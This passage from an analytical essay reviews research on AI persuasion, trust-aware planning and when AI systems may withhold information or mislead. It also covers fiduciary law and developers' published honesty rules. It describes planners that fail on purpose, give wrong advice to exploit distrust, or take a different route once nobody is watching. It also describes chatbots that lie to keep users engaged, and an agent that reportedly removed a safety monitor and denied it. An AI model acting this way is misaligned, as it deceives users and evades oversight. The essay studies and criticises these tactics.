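Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

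Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

However, low exposure can't explain the whole difference. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. Even if the covert effect came entirely from the 60% who saw a mention, their average effect would be only 0.034/0.6 ≈ 0.057, less than a sixth of the open effect. The covert chatbot raised the subject in passing, while the open conversation was entirely about it. In an earlier test on the same platform, covert persuasion about social media had a larger effect (0.168) when the researchers paid people to discuss social media.

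The comparison also favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded by the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the covert campaign's effect. Velez and colleagues tested only one policy, and people may hold firmer or weaker views on others.

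In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. One reason may be that it is hard to start the right conversation. But this does little to protect someone who asks an AI for advice, because that person has already chosen the subject. For example, Salvi and colleagues' chatbot could promote sponsored books to people who had come to choose a book. A car dealer's AI has the same opportunity when a buyer asks it about a car.

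## How does trust respond when the AI's goals differ, and can a planner exploit it?

People who use the same AI repeatedly can judge it by how its earlier advice turned out. In the models below, *trust* is a person's changing estimate of how well the AI will serve their goals, and it affects whether they follow its advice. A person can trust an AI's competence without trusting its motives. For example, a customer may believe that a garage's AI can spot a failing gearbox but doubt that it will report one honestly. Psychologists find that people quickly judge newcomers on both, which *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022) calls competence and warmth.

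Relying on an AI is *warranted* if following its advice leads to a better outcome than the person's alternative. People can trust an AI more or less than is warranted, and an AI that can predict these errors can account for them in its plans. It may have reason to do so even if it shares the person's goals and only has different information, and conflicting goals give it more reasons.

### Planning around trust

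Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a person and a robot arm clear three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The person could let the robot pick up each object or step in and do it themselves. The robot's planner had four parts:

1. A trust state, from 1 to 7, which the robot can't see and has to estimate.
2. A rule for how outcomes change trust. It rises when the robot succeeds and falls when the robot drops something.
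3. A rule for how trust changes behaviour. People step in more often when their trust is low and the object is fragile.
4. A planner that chooses each action for its immediate reward and for its effect on later trust.

The person and the robot had the same payoff, so Chen and colleagues assumed that nobody would expect deception and that trust depended only on how capable the robot seemed.

The trust-aware planner moved the bottles first, to build trust, and left the glass until last. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass, which was worth the most. The trust-aware robot's partners took over the glass 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 people, and 71% less often in a laboratory experiment with 20.

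Chen and colleagues then computed what the planner would do if the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. The robot reached for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person didn't step in, it deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that the person would take over the glass. In simulations, this plan scored higher than maximising trust (−1.36 points against −1.65). The robot made the person's reliance more warranted by pretending to be worse with bottles than it was. It couldn't speak, and a spoken warning about the glass might have worked without the pretence.

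### Trust that lets the robot go unwatched

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) studied a human supervisor who can watch a robot or do something else. The robot has a better map, so its most efficient route often looks wrong to the supervisor. Their planner chooses the route the supervisor expects while trust is low. Once trust is high and the supervisor is less likely to watch, it switches to the most efficient route.

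In an experiment with 79 students, each supervising ten tasks, the trust-aware robot ended with an average trust score of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took the lowest-cost route. The trust-aware robot also had a lower total cost to the team, including the supervisor's time, than a robot that always took the expected route. However, the analysis left out people who watched three tasks or fewer, and they may have been the ones who trusted the robot most.

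In the model, a robot that reaches its goal unwatched gains trust whatever route it took. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's map is right, in which case this does no harm. If the map might be wrong, they suggest penalising failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the planner doesn't seek complete trust.

An AI whose goals conflict with the user's could use the same method to swindle them. For example, a garage's AI could give honest advice about small repairs until the customer stopped checking, and then recommend an overhaul the car didn't need.

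Exploiting trust doesn't always harm people, though. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied people who didn't know a robot's objective and tried to infer it by assuming the robot acted rationally. A robot that planned around this assumption communicated more through its actions, and people became more involved in the task.

### Lowering trust on purpose

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a human and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the human should wear protective gear. Both want to avoid injury and save time, but the robot's scan gives it private information. Combining injury and delay into one cost gives these figures:

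| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust equals α/(α + β). A recommendation that turns out right adds 10 to α, and one that turns out wrong adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. The human follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the human does otherwise. Under *disuse*, the human ignores the robot and uses their own judgement, while under *reverse psychology*, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

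Suppose α is 50 and β is 100, so trust is 1/3, and the robot is sure there is a threat. If it expects reverse psychology, the expected costs are

recommending gear: 1/3 × 61 + 2/3 × 110 ≈ 93.7

recommending no gear: 2/3 × 61 + 1/3 × 110 ≈ 77.3.

The robot therefore gives the wrong advice. When the human finds the threat, their trust in the robot falls to 50/170, or 0.29, which makes them even more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends next time.

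The planner will also create distrust where there was none. If α and β are both 75, either recommendation has the same expected cost at the current site. But right advice would raise trust only to 0.53. Wrong advice would lower it to 0.44, which would make the human's response more predictable. The planner therefore gives the wrong advice, then uses the human's distrust to steer them. This is deception, because the human comes to believe that an accurate robot is inaccurate, even though their goals don't conflict.

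The planner doesn't manipulate trust under disuse, where a human who rejects its advice uses their own judgement. Wrong advice has no benefit if the human rejects it and does harm if they follow it.

### Paying the planner to seek trust

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to add a bonus whenever the robot's action increases trust:

reward at site k = task reward + λ(k) × (1 if trust rises, otherwise 0), where λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)).

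The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the last. The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Planner expects | Human actually | Score, no bonus | Final trust, no bonus | Score, bonus | Final trust, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Does the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
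| Reverse psychology | Uses own judgement | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Uses own judgement | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |

The bonus prevents much of the manipulation, but at the last site the bonus is almost zero, so the planner still gives a distrustful human the wrong advice. If distrustful people really do the opposite of what it advises, the bonus lowers the team's score, and a designer who cares only about the score would remove it. When trust started at 0.67, though, the bonus made almost no difference to the score in this case. If people don't do the opposite, the bonus recovers only about half of the score lost to the planner's mistaken assumption.

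The bonus also rewards trust, whether or not it is warranted. In this simulation only correct advice can raise trust, but other things also affect real people's trust. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes a study of investment advice in which people's feeling that an adviser cared about them mattered more than their confidence in its analysis. Giving the AI a name was enough to make them less reluctant to take its advice. A planner rewarded for gaining trust could use such cues without improving its advice.

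Guo and colleagues didn't test whether people respond to robots with reverse psychology, and their model covers only trust in the robot's competence. A person who suspected the robot's motives might stop using it altogether, and Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation could lead to this in the long run.

### When the robot wants something different

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), the task is again to search sites for threats, but the robot's goals may differ from the human's in how much weight they give to health and time. Simulated humans judged each recommendation by their own weights after seeing whether there was a threat.

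A mismatch in goals reduced trust mainly when threats were common (at 70% of sites, compared with 30%), because people with different goals disagree mostly about sites with threats. At a site without a threat, going unprotected is faster and harms nobody, so people with almost any weights on health and time will agree in hindsight that it was the right choice. At a site with a threat, someone who puts health first wants protection and someone who puts time first doesn't.

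Matching values didn't guarantee trust. When the human and the robot were both extremely cautious and threats were rare, the robot's advice fitted their shared values, but the human lost trust in it after seeing it repeatedly recommend protection at sites that had no threat.

Bhat and colleagues then tested 24 students at one fairly high threat level, with threats at 23 of 40 sites. Each student completed three missions, each with a different robot. One robot assumed the student shared its weights, one learned the student's weights but still based its advice on its own, and one learned and adopted the student's weights.

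| | Assumed shared weights | Learned but kept its own | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance wasn't. The robot gained almost no extra trust from modeling a student's values accurately unless it also acted on those values. The students could see the threat level and mostly made the same choices whatever the robot recommended, so the third robot may have gained trust largely by agreeing with them. The experiment didn't include a low-risk mission, so only the simulation supports the claim that mismatch matters less when risk is low.

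### Choosing between an AI and a person

People can respond to distrust by choosing another partner. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 675 people. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. If given, the points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Candidates earned more by returning less, and selectors could judge them only by a short message from each.

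Some candidates were bots running OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first study, they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. When selectors didn't know that some candidates were bots, they chose humans and bots about equally often. They underestimated the bots' returns by 5.4 points and, by the last round, overestimated the humans' returns by 4.0, apparently because they attributed the bots' higher returns to humans.

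In a second study, the researchers labelled the bots for some groups. Selectors who chose a partner picked the human 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five. By the end, they expected bots to return more than humans, though slightly less than the bots actually did. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across three experiments with 975 people.

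In the repeated trust games in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), participants also started with no preference but came to trust the AI more with experience. They were more tolerant when it didn't cooperate, which would help an AI that exploited them only occasionally.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less trusting, fair and cooperative in two-player games when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether it was. In Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game, by contrast, people who could chat with the AI cooperated with it at least as much as with a person.

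### The cost of an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) separated the effect of an AI's label from the effect of its behaviour by having humans play every part. Their 2,234 participants bargained in threes over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players didn't know their own label.

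In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round and players labelled human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI were also slightly less likely to be part of the final deal (83.5% against 88.2%), but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

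The penalty didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. Jiang and colleagues' selectors had a real difference in behaviour to learn about, but here there was none. Players may have expected "AI" opponents to accept less, or may have cared less about treating them fairly. The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people who send an AI to bargain for them might get a worse deal even if it bargains well.

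Reading advice can weaken the effect of its source label. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred to rely on an AI in 27.4% of dilemmas before they saw any advice, and in 46.8% when they could read good advice from each labelled source.

### Delegating without checking

Someone who trusts an AI enough to give it a task must also decide whether to check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The AI makes mistakes but has no goals of its own, so the conflict is between the worker and their employer, who loses more than the worker does if the task fails.

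In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The table adds the assumption that doing the task by hand costs the worker 3 points. In the last row, the worker is good at checking and catches 56% of the AI's errors.

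| | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check well | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

A worker who is poor at finding errors does best by not checking the AI's work, even though they know exactly how often it fails. The employer might mistake this for excessive trust. The model also predicts that a small improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to check it, can switch someone from doing every task by hand to delegating every task.

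*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which people change how much they check according to their trust, the errors they notice and the effort of checking. Someone who rarely checks notices few errors, so their trust stays high and they continue not to check. An AI with conflicting goals could exploit this by giving misleading advice only on the tasks people check least. Neither paper tests its model's predictions in an experiment.

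### Telling earned trust from managed trust

An AI can earn trust by giving good advice, or manage trust by choosing its advice partly for the effect on trust. Either can produce a high trust score, and behavioural measures don't separate them either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), for example, counts how many points people will send to an AI after learning that its goal is to maximise its own. This measures how much people will risk, but not whether the risk is warranted. Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether it is warranted, by comparing the returns people expected with what their partner actually returned.

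To detect directly whether an AI adviser is managing the user, testers could keep the facts fixed and vary how trusting the user appears. Guo and colleagues' reverse-psychology planner would fail this test because it gives trusting and distrustful humans opposite recommendations about the same site. An adviser may have good reason to explain more to a doubtful user, so testers should compare what it recommends and which risks it mentions, not the tone or length of its advice.

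Testers could also vary whether the AI expects anyone to check its work. Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot would change its route in response, so testers would need to determine whether the supervisor would have approved the new route after seeing the robot's map. For a garage's AI, testers could compare its advice on small and expensive repairs, and its advice to new customers and to regulars who have stopped asking for a second opinion. If the AI was accurate only until the customer stopped checking, a test that ended before that point would make it look trustworthy.

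## When may an AI withhold, bargain hard or mislead?

Testers can find out whether a garage's AI treats trusting customers differently, but someone still has to decide what it should tell them. That depends on whom the AI works for and what the listener can reasonably expect from it. An AI may be the user's adviser, the user's agent in dealings with others, the other side's agent, or a teammate with more information than the user. Advisers and teammates are supposed to share the user's goals, so the difficulty should come only from private information. A bargaining agent has private information and also has different goals from the person it is talking to.

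### The user's own adviser

A buyer who asks their own AI about a used car usually can't check the answer. The AI may leave out details that wouldn't change the decision, and it should keep other users' secrets. It should mention any gearbox fault it knows of, say how sure it is, and name anyone who pays for its recommendations. A false statement is very hard to defend here, because the buyer asked for accurate information.

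In law, a *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in another person's interest, and that person relies on the fiduciary's judgement. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the companies behind AI assistants can be fiduciaries too. They control how the assistant behaves, users can't see how they use that control, and users come to depend on the assistant over months. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. The duty comes from the undertaking, and Lange thinks a company can give one by designing an assistant that seems to care about the user's interests and invites reliance.

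Lange derives four duties from this. Loyalty means putting the user's interests first, and care means finding out whether the product harms people. Good faith limits why a company may change an assistant that people depend on, and candour requires the company to tell them what they need to know to protect themselves.

The duty of loyalty forbids conflicts of interest even when they do no harm. In Lange's example, a trustee invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits personally. She has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgement when she stands to profit from it. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so a rule against harming readers would hardly restrict a chatbot that pushed them. If the chatbot's owner had undertaken to act for the readers, the duty of loyalty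 would forbid the owner to let sponsorship shape the advice at all.

A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise they must keep it from affecting their judgement, and if they can't do that, they must stop the activity. A company could turn sponsors away, keep their names from the model that writes the answers, or stop giving advice on products it has a stake in.

Lange applies the same test to training. Training on feedback that tracks what benefits users creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is at first a question of care, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading and doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue is a conflict from the start, and it is hard to neutralise because the company's interest is part of what the model learns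 to pursue. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice. Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how the assistant treats users, with outside review and records of the reasons for each decision.

Other scholars doubt that fiduciary law can serve this purpose. Some regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which a clear enough contract could remove. Critics of earlier proposals to make all digital platforms fiduciaries objected that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, that courts couldn't enforce the duties at such a scale, and that calling platforms fiduciaries might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the claim to assistants that people use over long periods and presenting it as an addition to regulation.

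### The user's agent facing others

When an AI buys a car for someone, it should not tell the seller that person's budget or deadline. It should also protect secrets unrelated to the deal. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from OpenAI's current rules in which a user asks the model to write to colleagues about a change of restaurant. The model should leave out the user's pregnancy, which the user had mentioned in another conversation.

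Bluffing is harder to judge. Suppose the buyer will pay up to £8,000. The AI can honestly refuse to discuss the limit, or offer £6,500 and wait. If it says "our limit is £6,500", that is false. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to third parties, but a comment on the rule says that claims about what a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, because negotiators don't take them literally. This convention doesn't excuse inventing an offer from another dealer, because that is a claim about the world.

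The convention works only if both sides know it. A private seller who has never dealt with a bargaining AI may believe its stated "limit", much as receivers in the colour game took "Either" literally although it nearly always signalled green. An AI may also gain little by lying. In O'Neill and colleagues' territory game, telling agents to demand better terms helped them almost as much as telling them to deceive if necessary. This was only one game, played among AIs, but it suggests that an agent can bargain hard without saying anything false.

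### The other side's agent facing the user

Suppose the dealer's AI tells the buyer that it works for the dealer. It has given the buyer no undertaking, so on Lange's account it owes the buyer no loyalty, and seeking a high price for the dealer isn't a breach. It may keep the dealer's lowest price private and needn't recommend a cheaper car sold elsewhere. Lange's argument also requires long reliance, which a single purchase doesn't involve.

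A label might not be enough, however, because Lange notes that courts can recognise an undertaking even where the contract disclaims it. If small print calls the AI a "dealer's assistant" but the AI tells the buyer "let's find what's best for you", the buyer has some reason to think it is on their side. A company that wants its AI to be free to bargain against the buyer has to stop it from appearing to be on the buyer's side. A developer whose models serve both the buyer and the dealer also can't be loyal to both when they want opposite things. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

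Even if the dealer's AI owes the buyer no loyalty, it may not lie. If the buyer asks whether the gearbox is sound, the AI can answer truthfully or decline to answer. By the unravelling argument, a buyer who knows that the AI can't lie will suspect the worst if it declines. A ban on lying therefore gives some of the protection of a duty to disclose, but only to buyers who think to ask. That is a good reason to require the AI to disclose dangerous faults even when nobody asks. The AI could also keep its silence from suggesting a fault by never discussing any gearbox, even a good one, but the dealer would then find it harder to sell good cars.

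### A teammate who knows more

Lying is easiest to defend between teammates, because the lie is meant to help both. One example is the rescue robot that can explain its detour with either two truths or one shorter lie. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people recruited online to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 considered a team of two humans, 50 judged how a robot treated its human teammate, and 48 imagined having a robot as their teammate.

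They considered three ways of misleading a teammate:

- *Belief shaping*: saying that an area has been searched and is clear, when it isn't true, so that the teammate goes elsewhere.
- *A white lie*: saying that a door is blocked, because this explains a detour faster than the truth.
- *Manipulation through the environment*: blocking the teammate's route so that they have to unlock a door to which the other has no key. This makes the teammate's own route longer.

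For each, participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable this was, given that it helped the team. They then rated it again, assuming the teammate would probably find out.

People split into two camps on belief shaping, and it made little difference who was misleading whom or whether the teammate would find out. They were more willing to accept white lies, and about 60% approved of telling one to a robot. If the teammate would find out, people approved of white lies only when the teammate was a robot. They were ambivalent about blocking a human's route, though more accepting when a robot did it. About 60% approved of blocking a robot's route.

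Across all the questions, people judged robots and humans almost the same for misleading a human. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when the one being misled was a robot. With around 50 people in each group, a gap of that size on any single question could easily be due to chance.

The survey questions were hypothetical, and they made the lie easier to accept. The statements presented the benefit to the team as a fact, and communication in the scenarios was limited, which made a longer true explanation seem impractical. No respondent had to act on a false report. Respondents disagreed about such lies in the abstract, which is weak evidence that they would consent to hearing them from a machine.

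### The case for beneficial deception

The argument for beneficial deception is that a false belief sometimes leads to a better outcome than the truth, and that the listener would care more about the outcome than about being deceived. Earlier examples support the first claim. Speakers who exaggerated the value of a shape doubled their listeners' immediate reward, and a robot that dropped bottles on purpose kept a person from trusting it with a glass.

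Chakraborti and Kambhampati look to medicine for a precedent. An old Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, on the grounds that many get worse when they learn about their condition. Placebos can also relieve symptoms. But support for deceiving patients has fallen among doctors and patients, and medical ethics limits placebos to rare cases in which the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription.

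Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) claim in *Sweet Little Lies* that an emotional-support chatbot can deceive users for its own benefit without making them worse off. Their model is a form of Bayesian persuasion in which the chatbot's and the user's goals conflict. A user needs support with probability p, and only the chatbot knows whether they do. The chatbot earns 1 point if the user keeps talking. The user gains 1 − x by talking when they need support and x by stopping when they don't, so they talk only if they think they need support with probability at least x.

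If p is below x, the chatbot does best by telling everyone who needs support that they do, and telling the same to a share of the others equal to

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x.

Take p = 0.2 and x = 0.5. The chatbot lies to a quarter of the users who are fine, so it tells 40% of all users that they need support, and half of those don't. The users' average payoff is (1 − p)x = 0.4, the same as if the chatbot had said nothing, and Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception leaves users no worse off.

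But the lying chatbot should be compared with an honest one, not a silent one. If the chatbot told the truth, users who needed support would talk and the rest would stop, and the average payoff would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. So the lies deprive users of everything they could have gained from an honest chatbot, as with the used-car buyer whose adviser had committed to recommending some bad cars.

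Pahuja and colleagues also argue that self-knowledge protects users. If users correctly sense whether they need support 90% of the time, a chatbot can convince even those who feel fine only if it lies to at most about 3% of the users who don't need support. In that case, 22% of all users keep talking. With these numbers, however, the chatbot could keep 26% talking by telling everyone that they need support. That message would carry no information, and users who feel fine would ignore it, but those who already felt bad would stay. Self-knowledge therefore limits what a chatbot can make people believe but doesn't give it a reason to be honest.

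### Three replies

The most direct reply is that lies make the robot less credible. Suppose that, of every ten times the robot considers mentioning a door, it truthfully says the door is blocked once and falsely says so once to save time. A teammate who knows this can give the claim only a 50% chance of being true. They will have to check doors themselves, which takes up the time the lie saved, and the robot can't warn them quickly when a door really is blocked. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite, calls this "cumulative harm". Placebos have the same weakness, since they depend on trust that people lose as they learn how often doctors prescribe them.

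If the teammate never finds out, the AI keeps its credibility, but the teammate has lost the chance to decide. In a passage from its rules quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out that the user might regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat what it predicts they will decide as a decision they have already made. Medical law has moved in the same direction. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), Britain's highest court held a surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that she would never have had the operation.

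The AI may also be wrong about what is good for the person, and a lie makes the mistake harder to find. People ask a robot to explain a plan that doesn't fit what they know, and sometimes they know better. If the robot says that rubble blocks two corridors, a teammate who has just walked through one of them can correct it. If it falsely says that the door is blocked, the teammate has no reason to mention the corridor. Belief shaping is riskier still, because if the robot breaks down before it reaches the area it declared clear, its teammate will walk past anyone trapped there.

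An AI teammate may simplify, leave out what doesn't matter at the moment and postpone details in an emergency, as long as it gives those details when asked. False statements are easiest to defend when the team has agreed to them in advance, as in a training exercise. Chakraborti and Kambhampati wonder whether a user agreement could include consent to being deceived for the greater good, but such general consent would not solve the credibility problem.

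### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's rules for model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't guess which side they want to hear. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, barred agents from deception unless the instructions that applied to them explicitly authorised it.

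Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is stricter and makes honesty almost an absolute rule. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including through white lies or true statements chosen to mislead. Role-play and persuasive essays that a user asks for don't count as lies. The constitution would rule out the robot's story about the door and the buyer's agent's false "limit", which the lawyers' convention allows. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's reason for asking more of Claude than many people ask of themselves, which is that people need to be able to trust what AIs say as AIs become more capable and influential.

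OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators restrict what a model tells users. OpenAI ranks its own firm rules above an operator's instructions, and those above the user's. Mowshowitz, who compared the 2025 and 2026 versions, found this ranking essentially unchanged. In one 2025 example, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up other stores, and the model steers customers back to the shop's own products. Anthropic says operators can restrict Claude but can't turn it against its users. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

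OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec separately addresses the company's own conflict of interest by forbidding models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Both statements concern the developer's incentive, whereas the interests of an operator's sponsors reach the model through the system prompt. On Lange's account, a statement of intent would also need outside review.

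The sponsored flight is a hard case under both sets of rules. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer relevant information, but accepts that an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. Silence about a particular sponsor is withholding if the customer knows that the site favours certain airlines, but it is deception, by the definition used here, if the model lets the customer go on thinking that the advice is impartial.

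Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to take orders from a web page or from the other side in a negotiation. Anthropic's honesty rule also explicitly protects third parties. OpenAI's pregnancy example protects the user from a careless disclosure, but the right answer is obvious. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new examples, which he thinks give little guidance in difficult cases. An agent whose user tells it to bluff would be a better test.

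Models can also fall short of what a company wants, as described in its published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that a week before the update, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### What the law requires people to know

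Existing law covers disclosure more than bargaining. From August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer Californian law requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person might mistake them for humans. Companies that use AI to negotiate have a motive to avoid such labels, since players labelled "AI" got worse deals in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game.

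A buyer who knows they are talking to an AI still doesn't know whose interests it serves. That question falls mostly under older consumer law. The European Union requires traders to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments for higher ranking in search results. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects endorsers to disclose any connection with the seller that people wouldn't anticipate and that would affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Regulators wrote these rules mainly for search pages and human endorsers, so it is less clear how they apply to a recommendation an AI makes during a conversation. Disclosure may also not be enough, since clear "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on which e-books people chose.

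Besides requiring disclosure, the AI Act bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A support chatbot that told a quarter of its healthy users they needed help might fall outside this ban, because each would lose only a little time. It would still breach the duty of loyalty, which doesn't depend on how much anyone loses.
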